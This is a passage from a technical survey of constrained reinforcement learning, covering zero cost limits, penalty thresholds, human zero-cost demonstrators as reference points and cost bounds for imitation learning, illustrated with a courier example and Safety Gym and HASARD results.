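At a limit of zero, no policy has slack (a cost below the limit), so nothing pushes the multiplier $\lambda$ down. For the courier, the best Lagrangian value is $10-4\lambda$ for $\lambda$ up to 1, $7-\lambda$ from 1 to 2, and 5 above that. Every $\lambda$ from 2 upwards is therefore optimal. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) relies on slack to rule out such an unbounded range.

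A designer also can't use the simplest safety margin, training with a stricter limit than the one that matters. Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, use such a margin when an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. The tighter constraint absorbs estimation errors, so the resulting policy meets the original constraint with high probability. The loss in reward is roughly proportional to the margin divided by the slack. They also show that no algorithm can guarantee zero violation from such recordings without slack. At a limit of zero, this is because no algorithm can tell from a finite set of recordings whether an action never incurs cost or does so once in a billion times.

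### When a fixed penalty is enough

At a limit of 2, no fixed price singled out the right mixture of routes. A limit of zero is at a corner of the courier's frontier, so a fixed price works: any penalty above 2 makes the ring road the only best choice. In general, the threshold is

$$\lambda_{\min}=\max_{\pi:\,J_C(\pi)>0}\frac{J_R(\pi)-F(0)}{J_C(\pi)},$$

the most extra reward that any policy earns per unit of cost. For the courier, the fast route gives $(10-5)/4=1.25$ and the middle route gives $(7-5)/1=2$, so the threshold is 2. In a finite problem, it is enough to check the deterministic policies. There are finitely many of them, so the threshold is finite, provided that some policy has zero cost.

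This formula is of little use in training, because it requires the value of every policy. Thomas and colleagues give a sufficient penalty that depends on much less. In their setting, nothing is random, and an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives $-M$ at every later step. Ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and an agent in an irrecoverable state reaches a violation within $H$ steps. An unsafe action can then earn at most $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps, followed by $-M$ forever. A safe action leads to at least $r_{\min}$ forever. The safe action is better if

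$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H)-M\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}<\frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad M>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H}-r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty has to exceed 0.11 per step for $H=10$ and 151 per step for $H=500$. The penalty must be much larger for a car that takes a long time to brake, because discounting reduces the weight of violations far in the future.

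The appendix of the same work sketches a version for random environments, but the formula doesn't work as printed. It divides by $q\gamma^H-p$, where $p$ is the risk at which an action counts as unsafe and $q$ is a lower bound on the chance that such an action leads to a violation within $H$ steps. Because $q$ cannot exceed $p$, as stated in the appendix, the divisor is negative and the formula gives no valid penalty.

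Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, treat randomness differently. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of a violation as low as possible, even if that is above zero. For tasks in which a violation ends the episode, they propose a single penalty larger than

$$(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\,\frac{D}{\kappa}.$$

The diameter $D$ is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish from any state. The controllability $\kappa$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. It is 1 in the deterministic tasks they consider and approaches 0 as outcomes become more random. In their smallest example, each step has a reward of $-1$, the unsafe state is one step away and the goal is two. Without randomness, the penalty has to exceed 2, because otherwise the agent does better by entering the unsafe state than by walking to the goal. With a slip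 probability of 0.4, $\kappa$ falls to 0.2 and the formula gives a penalty five times as large. Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim that no smaller penalty works, but in their test on this example a smaller one, $1/\kappa$, also produced safe policies when the randomness was high, so the formula is better read as giving a sufficient penalty than the exact threshold.

### Why large penalties are fragile

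The courier's threshold was finite because there were only four routes. Suppose instead that each step in the square costs more the farther it is from the edge, and the courier can cut across the corner at any depth $x$ between 0 and 1. The time saved grows with $x$, so the reward is $5+2x$. The time spent in the square and the cost of each step both grow with $x$, so the cost is $x^2$. At a price $\lambda$ of 1 or more, the best depth is $x=1/\lambda$ and the cost is $1/\lambda^2$. A price of 10 reduces the cost to 0.01, but no finite price reduces it to zero. The frontier near zero is $5+2\sqrt d$, which is vertical at $d=0$. Robots with continuous positions can face the same problem.

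Neural networks add errors of their own. If a cost critic wrongly predicts a cost of 0.05 on the ring road, a multiplier of 2 turns this into a penalty of 0.1, but a multiplier of 100 turns it into a penalty of 5, which cancels the whole reward. Such errors are most likely near the square, where safe and unsafe positions look similar. Many neural policies also add random noise to every action, so every action has some chance of being taken and the true cost return may never be exactly zero.

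Experiments show the same trade-off. Thomas and colleagues found that a larger penalty led to fewer violations but slower growth in reward. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that small penalties produced unsafe policies in a grid world with lava, while large ones lengthened training. Very large penalties also caused problems for Sauté RL on a double pendulum. The range of penalties that work is therefore much narrower for a neural network than for the courier.

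### Experiments with tight and zero limits

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, lowered the usual Safety Gym cost limit from 25 to 0 on tasks in which a robot pushes a box to a goal. In their own method, SEMDP, a learned policy chooses where the robot should go next, and a path planner finds a route there that avoids the obstacles. The table gives the share of episodes in which the trained robot delivered the box, followed by the average cost.

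| Task | SEMDP | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPush1 | 84%, 0.00 | 77%, 5.04 | 0%, 8.34 | 8%, 1.39 |
| CarPush1 | 88%, 0.00 | 83%, 14.44 | 2%, 2.28 | 11%, 3.64 |
| PointPush2 | 57%, 0.00 | 40%, 27.40 | 3%, 4.81 | 2%, 4.73 |
| CarPush2 | 58%, 0.25 | 38%, 41.58 | 1%, 54.02 | 0%, 7.28 |

The Lagrangian agents delivered hardly any boxes and still exceeded the cost limit. Yang and colleagues attribute the agents' low rewards to unstable training under the stricter limit. CPO, which extends trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), delivered many boxes, but its cost stayed far above zero. With a four-legged robot, both Lagrangian agents reached zero cost but delivered no boxes.

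SEMDP shows that these tasks allow high reward at almost no cost, so the Lagrangian agents were far below the frontier. The zero limit may not be the only reason, because Yang and colleagues say that earlier safe methods had also made little progress on box-pushing. SEMDP also has an advantage because its planner has information about which objects are dangerous and senses where they are. The averages are also noisy. PPO-Lagrangian's cost on CarPush2 was 54.02 in the first evaluation but 4.16 in a second that continued after each delivery, although that change should hardly affect an agent that delivers 1 per cent of its boxes.

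Nangue Tasse and colleagues also used a limit of zero, on a version of PointGoal1 in which touching a hazard ends the episode. Zero was the best limit they found for CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, yet both agents still failed often. TRPO with the learned penalty failed far less often, but also had lower returns.

A cost limit of zero can be feasible but leave little reward to gain. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) trained teams of agents to win battles in the video game StarCraft, with lost units as the cost. No method met a limit of zero casualties within the same number of interactions with the game. When they weighted cost five times as heavily as reward, the agents avoided combat, which is an easy way to prevent losses, and won no battles. It is unknown whether a team could win those battles without losses, because no demonstrator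 had done so.

Liu and colleagues tested cost limits of 25, 15 and 5, but not 0. Their results on PointGoal1 show how much reward falls as the limit tightens. They trained two standard algorithms, SAC and TD3, with an ordinary multiplier and with SGPC. Each entry gives average reward and cost.

| Limit | SAC-Lagrangian | TD3-Lagrangian | SAC-SGPC | TD3-SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20.6, 21.3 | 23.5, 24.1 | 25.6, 12.6 | 23.3, 9.6 |
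| 15 | 17.5, 11.7 | 23.9, 15.8 | 19.4, 4.1 | 22.7, 6.3 |
| 5 | 17.6, 5.1 | 22.7, 4.1 | 18.7, 1.8 | 22.1, 3.0 |

The TD3 agents lost only 3 to 5 per cent of their reward between the loosest and the tightest limit. SAC-SGPC lost 27 per cent, but its standard deviation rose from 1.4 to 9.7, so a few failed runs may explain much of the drop. Liu and colleagues report that the Lagrangian agents tended to oscillate more as the limit tightened. On Hopper with a limit of 5, TD3-Lagrangian ended with an average cost of 390. These results do not show what would happen at a limit of zero, because even a limit of 5 allows some cost.

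### A small positive limit

A small positive limit lets the Lagrange multiplier fall again after a bad batch of episodes, and it lets the designer train with a stricter limit than the one the policy must meet. With a limit of 0.05, the courier's best reward is 5.1 and the optimal multiplier is still 2. Slack also bounds the optimal multiplier, but the bound depends on which safe policy the designer knows. If the only known safe policy is to stay at the depot, which earns 0, the bound is $(5.1-0)/0.05=102$. If the designer knows about the ring road, which earns 5, the bound is $(5.1-5)/0.05=2$. A demonstrator who earns a high reward at zero cost can therefore make the bound much tighter.

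Structural Dual Adaptation, the method that solves for the price directly, also needs this room. Yu and colleagues prove a bound on the violation that assumes a policy with slack $\sigma>0$. If the maximum price is high enough, the largest violation $v$ that the bound allows satisfies $v(v+\sigma)=\Delta/\beta$, where $\Delta$ is the most reward that any policy could gain over the policy with slack. For $\Delta=5$, keeping $v$ at 0.1 requires a $\beta$ of about 83 when the slack is 0.5, and nearly 500 when the slack is close to zero. Their bound on lost reward grows in proportion to $\beta$, so it is about six times looser in the second case. Their optimality result also assumes that the limit is above zero. The formula for the right $\beta$ divides by the weighted average of episode costs, which is zero when the limit is zero.

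An agent trained with a positive cost limit may still incur no measured cost. On Hopper with a limit of 5, SAC-SGPC incurred no cost in 500 test episodes and earned a reward of 1,046, compared with 1,121 at a limit of 25. This is encouraging, but an agent that incurred cost in one episode in 200 would still have about an 8 per cent chance of completing 500 episodes without any.

The argument against a positive limit is that an agent has a reason to use whatever cost the limit allows. Under a limit of 0.01 per delivery, a firm with 1,000 deliveries a day could send ten of them along the corner street. The town may accept this if each unit of cost is a ride through an empty square, but if each unit is a collision with a pedestrian, the other 990 deliveries do not make up for it. In that case, the designer needs protection that does not depend on a learned penalty, such as an override or a planner.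 The planner used by Yang and colleagues can keep the robot farther from each obstacle than the rule requires. This margin is still available when the limit is zero, because the robot can add distance even though its cost cannot go below zero.

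## A human who incurs no cost as a reference point

A cost limit of zero is worth imposing only if some useful policy can meet it. The most direct evidence that one can is a person who has done the task without incurring any cost. Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded a person doing this on all four of their test tasks and compared every trained agent with the recordings.

### What a clean record proves

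Suppose a courier has always ridden the ring road anticlockwise, for a reward of 4 and no cost. The courier's reward return and cost return depend only on the occupancy measure, which is how often the courier visits each state-action pair on average. This measure satisfies the same flow constraints as any policy's, because the constraints only describe how the environment moves from one state to the next. Some policy $\pi_H$ therefore has the same occupancy measure as the courier, and so the same returns, even though a policy depends only on the current state and people remember, get tired and change their minds.

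If the cost return of $\pi_H$ is zero, the policy is feasible at $d=0$. The best feasible policy does at least as well, and loosening the limit never rules a policy out, so

$$F(d)\ \ge\ F(0)\ \ge\ J_R(\pi_H)\qquad\text{for every } d\ge 0.$$

The human's reward makes the reference useful because it shows that the highest reward achievable at zero cost is at least 4. Showing only that zero cost is feasible would be a weak result, since a courier who never leaves the depot also has zero cost.

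The inequality does not make the human optimal, since the courier could ride the ring road clockwise and earn 5. The SafeQIL recordings show a similar gap. For two tasks, Papadopoulos and Vouros added new sessions to the original 40 episodes and report the human's average reward over 40, 80, 160 and 320 episodes. On CarPush2 it rises from 7.46 to 7.92, 8.59 and 8.96, always at zero cost. Because each average includes the earlier episodes, the last 160 must have averaged about 9.3, a quarter more than the first 40. The same calculation for PointGoal1 gives a rise from 11.39 to 13.1. Both gains are too large to be chance if the printed spreads describe the variation between episodes. The human was still improving, so the first 40 recordings were below the frontier.

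### The human and the unconstrained agent

The table compares those 40 episodes with SAC trained on reward alone. Each SAC score is an average over three training runs.

| Task | Human: reward, cost | SAC: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 11.39, 0.00 | 27.47, 49.15 |
| PointCircle2 | 24.28, 0.00 | 58.81, 392.20 |
| CarButton1 | 14.11, 0.00 | 19.49, 299.27 |
| CarPush2 | 7.46, 0.00 | 1.50, 245.36 |

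On the two Point tasks, SAC earns about 2.4 times the human's reward by ignoring the constraint cost. On CarButton1 it earns 38 per cent more, but this lead is uncertain because the standard deviation is 3.50 across SAC's three runs and 5.67 across the human's scores. On CarPush2, SAC violates the constraints and still earns only a fifth of what the human earns without touching anything forbidden.

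CarPush2 also shows that an unconstrained agent's reward is not an upper bound. The human earned 7.46, so the best policy with no cost limit must earn at least that much, and SAC falls far below the best achievable reward. Results also depend on the algorithm. PPO, which Papadopoulos and Vouros trained in two configurations, earned about 11.7 on CarButton1 at a cost above 430, so the human has a higher reward and a lower cost there as well.

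On the other three tasks, random mixtures of the human and SAC give a lower bound on the frontier at every cost in between. On PointGoal1, a mixture with an average cost of 25 would earn

$$11.39+25\times\frac{27.47-11.39}{49.15}\approx 19.6.$$

### How firmly forty episodes establish zero

An average of 0.00 over 40 episodes doesn't prove that the human never slips. Let $p$ be the probability that an episode contains a violation. If the episodes are independent, the chance that all 40 are clean is $(1-p)^{40}$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

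$$(1-p)^{40}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/40}\approx 0.072.$$

So the recordings are compatible with a violation in up to about one episode in 14. On PointGoal1 and CarPush2, where none of the 320 episodes had a violation, the bound falls to 0.93 per cent. The human's habits changed between sessions, but the bound still applies to the average risk, because for a given average, a record with no violations is most likely when the risk is constant.

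A small risk of a bad episode can still mean a substantial average cost. Suppose a bad episode by the human incurs as much cost as an average episode by SAC. On CarButton1, which has only the 40 recordings, the upper bound on the human's average cost is then $0.072\times 299.27$, or about 22, close to the limit of 25 that many studies use. On PointGoal1, with all 320 episodes, the bound is less than 0.5.

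The human's slips matter less to whether a zero-cost policy exists. If the simulator has no randomness after it lays out the objects, the same key presses from the same start produce the same clean run, so each recording proves that its layout allows one. The 7.2 per cent is then a bound on the share of layouts that allow no clean run, and it no longer depends on how often the human slips.

All this assumes that nobody filtered the episodes. A demonstrator who violates the rule in one episode out of five can still produce 40 episodes without violations in about 50 attempts. Papadopoulos and Vouros do not report how many attempts the human made or whether they discarded any. They wanted safe demonstrations and recorded the cost of every step, so they could easily have dropped episodes with violations, which would be reasonable for a training set. A cost of 0.00 over 320 episodes of pushing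 a box with a keyboard-driven car is consistent with either a very careful driver or the removal of episodes with violations.

Discarding episodes can also inflate the human's reward. Suppose roadworks close the ring road on one day in five, and on those days the courier must either stay at the depot and earn 0 or break the rule. The best zero-cost policy averages $0.8\times5=4$. A courier who rides through the square on the closed days and then deletes those recordings would show an average reward of 5 at zero cost, which no policy can achieve. To rule this out, a study would have to report the number of attempts and the starting layout of each discarded attempt.

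### What the human can see and do

The policy $\pi_H$ depends on the full state of the environment, but an agent acts on its sensor readings. Suppose market stalls stand on the corner street on some mornings and in a parallel lane on the others, and riding among them incurs a cost. A courier who can see the stalls takes whichever route is clear and earns 7 every day at no cost. An agent that cannot see them has to take the ring road to avoid the cost, and earns 5. The courier and the agent both act optimally given what they can observe, so the human's score would be the wrong target for the agent.

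Papadopoulos and Vouros do not describe what the human saw on the screen. This matters most on PointCircle2, where the robot's task sensors cover the circle but not the walls. Even so, the robot's readings seem nearly sufficient. One agent that learned from the demonstrations earned a reward of 26.29 there, slightly more than the human, at an average cost of 5.49.

The difference in controls favours the agent. A keyboard offers only a few fixed commands, while the agent can choose any strength of push or turn, including those available through the keyboard. Coarse steering may therefore have reduced the human's reward, but it cannot have made the human's result unattainable for the agent. However, the human also had the advantage of knowing which objects to avoid without having to work it out from recordings.

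### A human reference that need not be zero

Human players can also serve as a reference when the cost limit is above zero. In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) built six tasks in the video game Doom's engine, each with three difficulty levels. An episode lasts up to 60 seconds. The cost limit is 5 or 50 depending on the task, chosen to be demanding but leave some margin for error.

The human scores are averages over 10 episodes per setting. Yu and colleagues compare them with the scores of PPO with Structural Dual Adaptation, which has access to the cost. Each entry lists the human's reward first and then the agent's.

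| Task | What incurs cost | Limit | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | carrying too many weapons | 50 | 18.60, 19.46 | 16.85, 14.22 | 9.00, 2.87 |
| Volcanic Venture | standing on lava | 50 | 57.12, 44.49 | 42.91, 33.71 | 35.27, 28.22 |
| Remedy Rush | picking up harmful items | 5 | 51.04, 39.07 | 34.72, 44.02 | 36.91, 26.21 |
| Collateral Damage | hitting bystanders with rockets | 5 | 42.33, 43.96 | 17.34, 31.09 | 16.40, 17.60 |
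| Precipice Plunge | injury from long falls | 50 | 243.09, 243.30 | 226.11, 172.40 | 104.62, 95.02 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | harming creatures or oneself with explosions | 5 | 31.54, 27.24 | 34.66, 22.72 | 37.10, 20.82 |

The agent's average cost was within the limit in all 18 settings. It earned more reward than the human in six of them: three at level 1, two at level 2 and one at level 3.

| Setting | Agent's lead in reward | Human's cost | Agent's cost |
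|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden, level 1 | 4.6% | 42.83 | 12.80 |
| Remedy Rush, level 2 | 26.8% | 1.22 | 4.67 |
| Collateral Damage, level 1 | 3.9% | 4.11 | 3.01 |
| Collateral Damage, level 2 | 79.3% | 3.10 | 4.44 |
| Collateral Damage, level 3 | 7.3% | 4.99 | 3.52 |
| Precipice Plunge, level 1 | 0.1% | 46.88 | 43.09 |

In four settings the agent earned slightly more reward than the human and incurred less cost. In the two settings where it earned much more reward, it also incurred more cost than the human. A limit of 5 allows that extra cost, so the agent did better at the stated task, but neither the agent nor the human did better on both measures.

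Ten episodes are too few to tell whether the small leads are real. If a player's scores vary by 15 per cent from one episode to the next, the average of ten has a standard error of about 5 per cent. On Remedy Rush, the human scored higher on level 3 than on level 2, even though level 3 has half as many health vials, more harmful items and longer spells of darkness. Practice or luck may explain this, and either would make the level 2 score easier for the agent to beat. The agent's figures also come from the end of training, not from separate test episodes.

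Still, the result improves on those of the original benchmark. In the experiments of Tomilin and colleagues, no agent whose average cost was within the limit earned more reward than the human in any setting. PPO with PID control, which they consider the strongest method overall, came close on Collateral Damage, where it earned more than the human at levels 1 and 2 but had average costs of 5.03 and 5.12, just over the limit.

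A human who incurs some cost is a less informative reference point for strict safety than one who incurs none. The Armament Burden player shows that a reward of 18.60 is possible at a cost of 42.83. Mixing that player with one who stands still shows that at least half the reward is possible at half the cost, but at zero cost the mixture earns nothing. Tomilin and colleagues designed the tasks so that an agent can always avoid cost, but the human did not try to find out how much reward is possible while doing so. On Volcanic Venture, for example, the player's average cost was between 45 and 50 at every level, which suggests that the player was using the full allowance.

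On Precipice Plunge, that allowance may have added very little reward. At level 1, an agent with a fixed penalty equal to the cost earned 237.72 at a cost of 0.69. The human earned only 2 per cent more, at a cost of 46.88. The penalty did not reliably work this well, though. In another experiment with the same penalty weight, Tomilin and colleagues report a reward of 196.93 at a cost of 2.29.

### Other reference points

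A human is one of several possible references for a trained agent. On PointGoal1, four of them line up as follows.

| Reference | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 | 0 |
| Human | 11.39 | 0.00 |
| TD3-SGPC, which sees the cost, with a limit of 5 | 22.1 | 3.0 |
| SAC, trained on reward alone | 27.47 | 49.15 |

The third row comes from the experiments by Liu and colleagues, so differences in training and testing may account for part of the gap. With only the human and SAC, the frontier seems to rise by about 0.33 per unit of cost. But TD3-SGPC earns almost 11 more than the human for a cost of 3. Either the first few units of cost add reward at more than ten times the average rate, or the human's 11.39 is well below what a zero-cost policy could earn. The human scored higher in later sessions, so the second explanation is at least partly true.

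Training an agent that sees the cost also helps to explain failures. If that agent succeeds where one without the cost signal fails, the missing signal is the likely reason. Papadopoulos and Vouros trained no such agent, so their comparison cannot separate the difficulty of a task from the difficulty of learning it without the cost. Yang and colleagues' Lagrangian agents delivered almost no boxes on CarPush2 even though they saw every cost, so a poor result on that task is weak evidence about hidden constraints.

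Unconstrained agents help to show how much reward an agent can gain by ignoring the rules, but HASARD confirms that they can be a poor guide. In at least six of its 18 settings, the human earned more reward than unconstrained PPO at a lower cost, which contradicts Tomilin and colleagues' description of PPO as setting an upper bound on reward in every environment. On Armament Burden at level 1, PPO earned a reward of 9.68, about half the human's, at a cost of 109.30. Exceeding the carrying capacity slows the player, so the same mistake can raise the cost and lower the reward.

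A robot that stands still marks the lower end of the scale. On PointGoal1, it neither approaches nor leaves its goal, so its reward is 0, and its cost is 0 unless it starts in a hazard. Any agent with a negative reward does worse than this robot. On CarButton1, standing still may incur some cost because the gremlins move.

This comparison guards against mistaking inaction for safety. Tomilin and colleagues also trained agents at level 1 on a version of HASARD with a cost limit of zero and severe consequences for violations, such as ending the episode. On Armament Burden, the Lagrangian agent had an average cost of 0.00 and a reward of 0.01. It also earned almost no reward on four other tasks. The exception was Precipice Plunge, where it earned a reward of 194.4 at a cost of 0.65 by learning to climb down the cave without falling.

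## What copying the demonstrator guarantees about cost

An agent that copies a zero-cost demonstrator can avoid cost without observing it, but only if it does nothing the demonstrator didn't do. Common methods guarantee only an approximate copy, which can still incur high cost.

### Cost can arise only outside the support

A zero-cost demonstrator's policy $\pi_H$, like any policy that meets a cost limit of zero, visits only state-action pairs with zero cost. For any other policy $\pi$, those pairs drop out of the sum that gives the cost return, which leaves

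$$J_C(\pi)=\sum_{(s,a)\notin\,\mathrm{supp}(\pi_H)}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)\ \le\ c_{\max}\sum_{(s,a)\notin\,\mathrm{supp}(\pi_H)}\rho_\pi(s,a),$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single step. The agent's cost return is at most $c_{\max}$ times the occupancy that it places outside the support.

Suppose a courier always takes the ring road, and an agent does the same on nine days out of ten but takes the corner street on the tenth. If the corner street takes six time steps, one of them in the square, the agent spends an average of 0.6 steps per delivery outside the support. The bound is therefore 0.6, while the true cost is 0.1, because the bound counts all six steps as violations when only the one in the square is.

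The agent can choose the demonstrator's actions more or less often than the demonstrator did. If the courier rides the ring road clockwise on half the days, for a reward of 5, and anticlockwise on the others, for a reward of 4, an agent that always rides clockwise earns 5 instead of the courier's average of 4.5, still at no cost. The agent can also join the first half of one recorded route to the second half of another if both pass through the same state. It can always stay inside the support unless it reaches a state where the demonstrator's episodes ended, because the demonstrator must have continued from every other state that a recorded action can lead to.

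The argument needs a state description that includes everything the cost depends on. It also concerns the true support, not the recorded sample.

### A limit on how much more often

Suppose the agent visits no pair more than $k$ times as often as the demonstrator does, so that $\rho_\pi(s,a)\le k\,\rho_{\pi_H}(s,a)$ everywhere. Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up gives

$$J_C(\pi)\le k\,J_C(\pi_H).$$

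If the demonstrator's cost is zero, the agent's is zero too, however large $k$ is, provided that it is finite.

*Quantilizers*, Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper on limiting the harm a powerful optimiser can do, bounds expected cost relative to a base distribution, such as the actions a human would take. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected reward and samples from the base distribution restricted to the top fraction $q$ of its probability mass. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the base distribution, so the expected cost is at most $1/q$ times as high. This holds for every non-negative cost function, including one that nobody has written down.

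For example, suppose a courier takes the ring road on 90 per cent of days, the corner street on 9 per cent and the fast route on 1 per cent, for an average reward of 5.23 and an average cost of 0.13. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ drops the ring road and keeps the other two routes in the same proportions, so it takes the corner street 90 per cent of the time and the fast route 10 per cent. The average reward rises to 7.3 and the average cost to 1.3, exactly ten times the courier's average cost.

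An agent can repeat a demonstrator's rare mistakes much more often than the demonstrator makes them. Even after 320 clean episodes on PointGoal1, the human's true average cost could be just under 0.5, if a bad episode has the same cost as one of SAC's. An agent with $k=10$ could then have an average cost of almost 5. A limit on the ratio at each decision is much weaker than a limit on the occupancy ratio, because the ratios multiply over successive decisions. An agent that at most doubles the probability of any action can make a particular sequence of ten actions 1,024 times as likely.

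### Why the direction of the divergence matters

Most imitation methods do not limit this ratio. They minimise an average measure of difference, usually the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. Its two directions are

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_H)=\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_H(x)},\qquad D_{KL}(\pi_H\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_x \pi_H(x)\log\frac{\pi_H(x)}{\pi(x)},$$

where $x$ stands for a complete episode and $\pi(x)$ for its probability under the policy. The first is infinite if the agent ever does something that the demonstrator never does, because the denominator is then zero. Any finite value therefore keeps the agent inside the support, at zero cost. The second only averages over what the demonstrator does, so it stays finite when the agent leaves the support.

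An agent that copies the ring-road courier with probability 0.9 and otherwise rides straight across the square has an average cost of 0.4. The divergence from the agent to the demonstrator is infinite, but the divergence from the demonstrator to the agent is $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105.

A small value in this second direction still limits the cost. If a share $v$ of the agent's episodes leaves the support, the divergence is at least $-\log(1-v)$, so

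$$J_C(\pi)\le C_{\max}\big(1-e^{-D_{KL}(\pi_H\|\pi)}\big),$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost that an episode can have. For the courier this gives $4\times 0.1=0.4$, the true cost. The bound reaches zero only if the divergence does.

A program can estimate only the direction with the weaker guarantee, $D_{KL}(\pi_H\|\pi)$, from recordings alone. It looks up the probability that the agent gives to each recorded action, and the part of the divergence that depends on the agent is exactly the loss that behavioural cloning minimises. The other direction requires the demonstrator's probabilities for whatever the agent does, including in places where there are no recordings. Adversarial imitation avoids this problem by training a discriminator on samples from both the agent and the demonstrator. But GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, even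 if the two behaviours have nothing in common. For the agent that crosses the square one day in ten, this divergence is about 0.04.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters if the policy network is too simple to copy the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator avoids a hazard by steering at −1 or +1 equally often, and any steering value between −0.5 and 0.5 hits it. If the network can only output a bell curve, the cloning loss is lowest for a curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. About 38 per cent of the network's actions then hit the hazard, although none of the demonstrator's did. Minimising the divergence in the opposite direction would favour a narrow curve on one side.

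### How small errors add up

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out what cloning errors can cost in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, published in 2010. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the cloned policy picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. If an episode has $T$ steps and no step costs more than 1, then

$$J_C(\pi)\le J_C(\pi_H)+T^2\epsilon.$$

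One factor of $T$ counts the chances to make a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that may follow it. After a mistake, the agent can be in a state that is not in the recordings, where $\epsilon$ no longer describes its behaviour, and in the worst case it incurs a cost at every remaining step. With $T=1000$ and an error of 1 in 100,000 per step, the bound is $1000^2\times 0.00001=10$ units of cost. The average cost reaches this bound if 1 per cent of episodes go wrong at the first step and incur a cost of 1,000 each. If the errors are spread evenly over the episode, the average is about 5.

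Forty recordings of 1,000 steps each are too few to establish such a low error rate. Even if a clone matched the demonstrator on 40,000 new, independent steps, the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate would be about 7.5 in 100,000, and the bound on cost would be 75.

The worst case is more realistic in some tasks than in others. In PointCircle2, a robot that drifts beyond the walls incurs a cost at every step until it returns, and if the demonstrator never crossed the walls, the demonstrations don't show how to get back. In PointGoal1, a robot that clips a small hazard may leave it after a few steps.

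DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross and Bagnell published with Geoffrey Gordon in 2011, makes use of this difference. The agent practises, the demonstrator labels the states it reaches with the right action, and the program adds these labels to the data and trains again. The error rate then refers to the states that the agent itself visits. Apart from a term that shrinks with more rounds, the bound becomes

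$$J_C(\pi)\le J_C(\pi_H)+u\,T\epsilon,$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. If the demonstrator can always recover at a cost of 5, the example's 10 units fall to $5\times1000\times0.00001=0.05$. If a mistake cannot be corrected, $u$ can be as large as 1,000 and nothing improves. DAgger also changes what the data mean. The demonstrator now labels states inside hazards, so a learner can no longer treat every state in the data as safe.

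More recent work is kinder to plain cloning. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, from 2024, that the second factor of $T$ is often unnecessary. They measure the error over complete episodes instead of single steps. For a deterministic demonstrator and $n$ recorded episodes, the loss from cloning is at most a constant times

$$R\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

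where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $R$ is the largest total that an episode can reach. Applied to cost, $R$ is $C_{\max}$. If a delivery can never cost more than 4, it makes no difference whether it takes ten time steps or ten thousand, provided that a longer route does not require a more complicated policy. They also show that, without further assumptions, practising with a demonstrator's corrections cannot improve on this in the worst case. The guarantee still needs a lot of data. With 40 episodes and only about 22,000 candidate policies, whose logarithm is 10, the fraction is a quarter, so the bound is a quarter of the worst possible cost, before the constant.

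These results suit tasks with only a few possible actions. A robot with continuous controls never repeats the demonstrator's action exactly, so its error has to be measured as the distance between the two actions. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie proved that on some tasks, any smooth, deterministic policy learned from recordings alone makes larger errors in use than on the recordings, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This is true even if the robot itself damps small disturbances and the demonstrator's policy is smooth.

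A demonstrator who never drifts in some direction never shows how to correct that drift, and a copy may amplify it. An error of 0.1 millimetres that grows by 5 per cent per step reaches 13 millimetres after 100 steps and 1.7 metres after 200. The theorem does not cover demonstrations that are spread out enough to show corrections, or more complicated policies, such as those that plan several actions at once. A human who steers unsteadily may therefore be more useful to copy than one who steers perfectly.

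### SCOPIL: reward within a bounded divergence

Cloning ignores the reward. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, presented SCOPIL, a forerunner of SafeQIL that uses both the reward and the demonstrations. It maximises reward while keeping the agent close to the demonstrator:

$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi)+\mathcal{H}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{KL}(\pi_H\,\|\,\pi)\le\delta.$$

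$\mathcal{H}$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness that SAC adds to the reward to encourage exploration. The divergence takes the place of the cost in an ordinary Lagrangian method, so the multiplier rises while the agent is too far from the demonstrator. In each training step, SAC improves the policy on

$$J_R(\pi)+\alpha\mathcal{H}(\pi)-\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]-\alpha\mathcal{H}(\pi)-\delta\Big),$$

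with $\alpha$ the weight on entropy and $\mathcal{D}$ the recorded pairs. The expectation is the cloning loss. Entropy also appears inside the bracket, so that the constraint does not force the policy to reproduce the recorded actions too rigidly.

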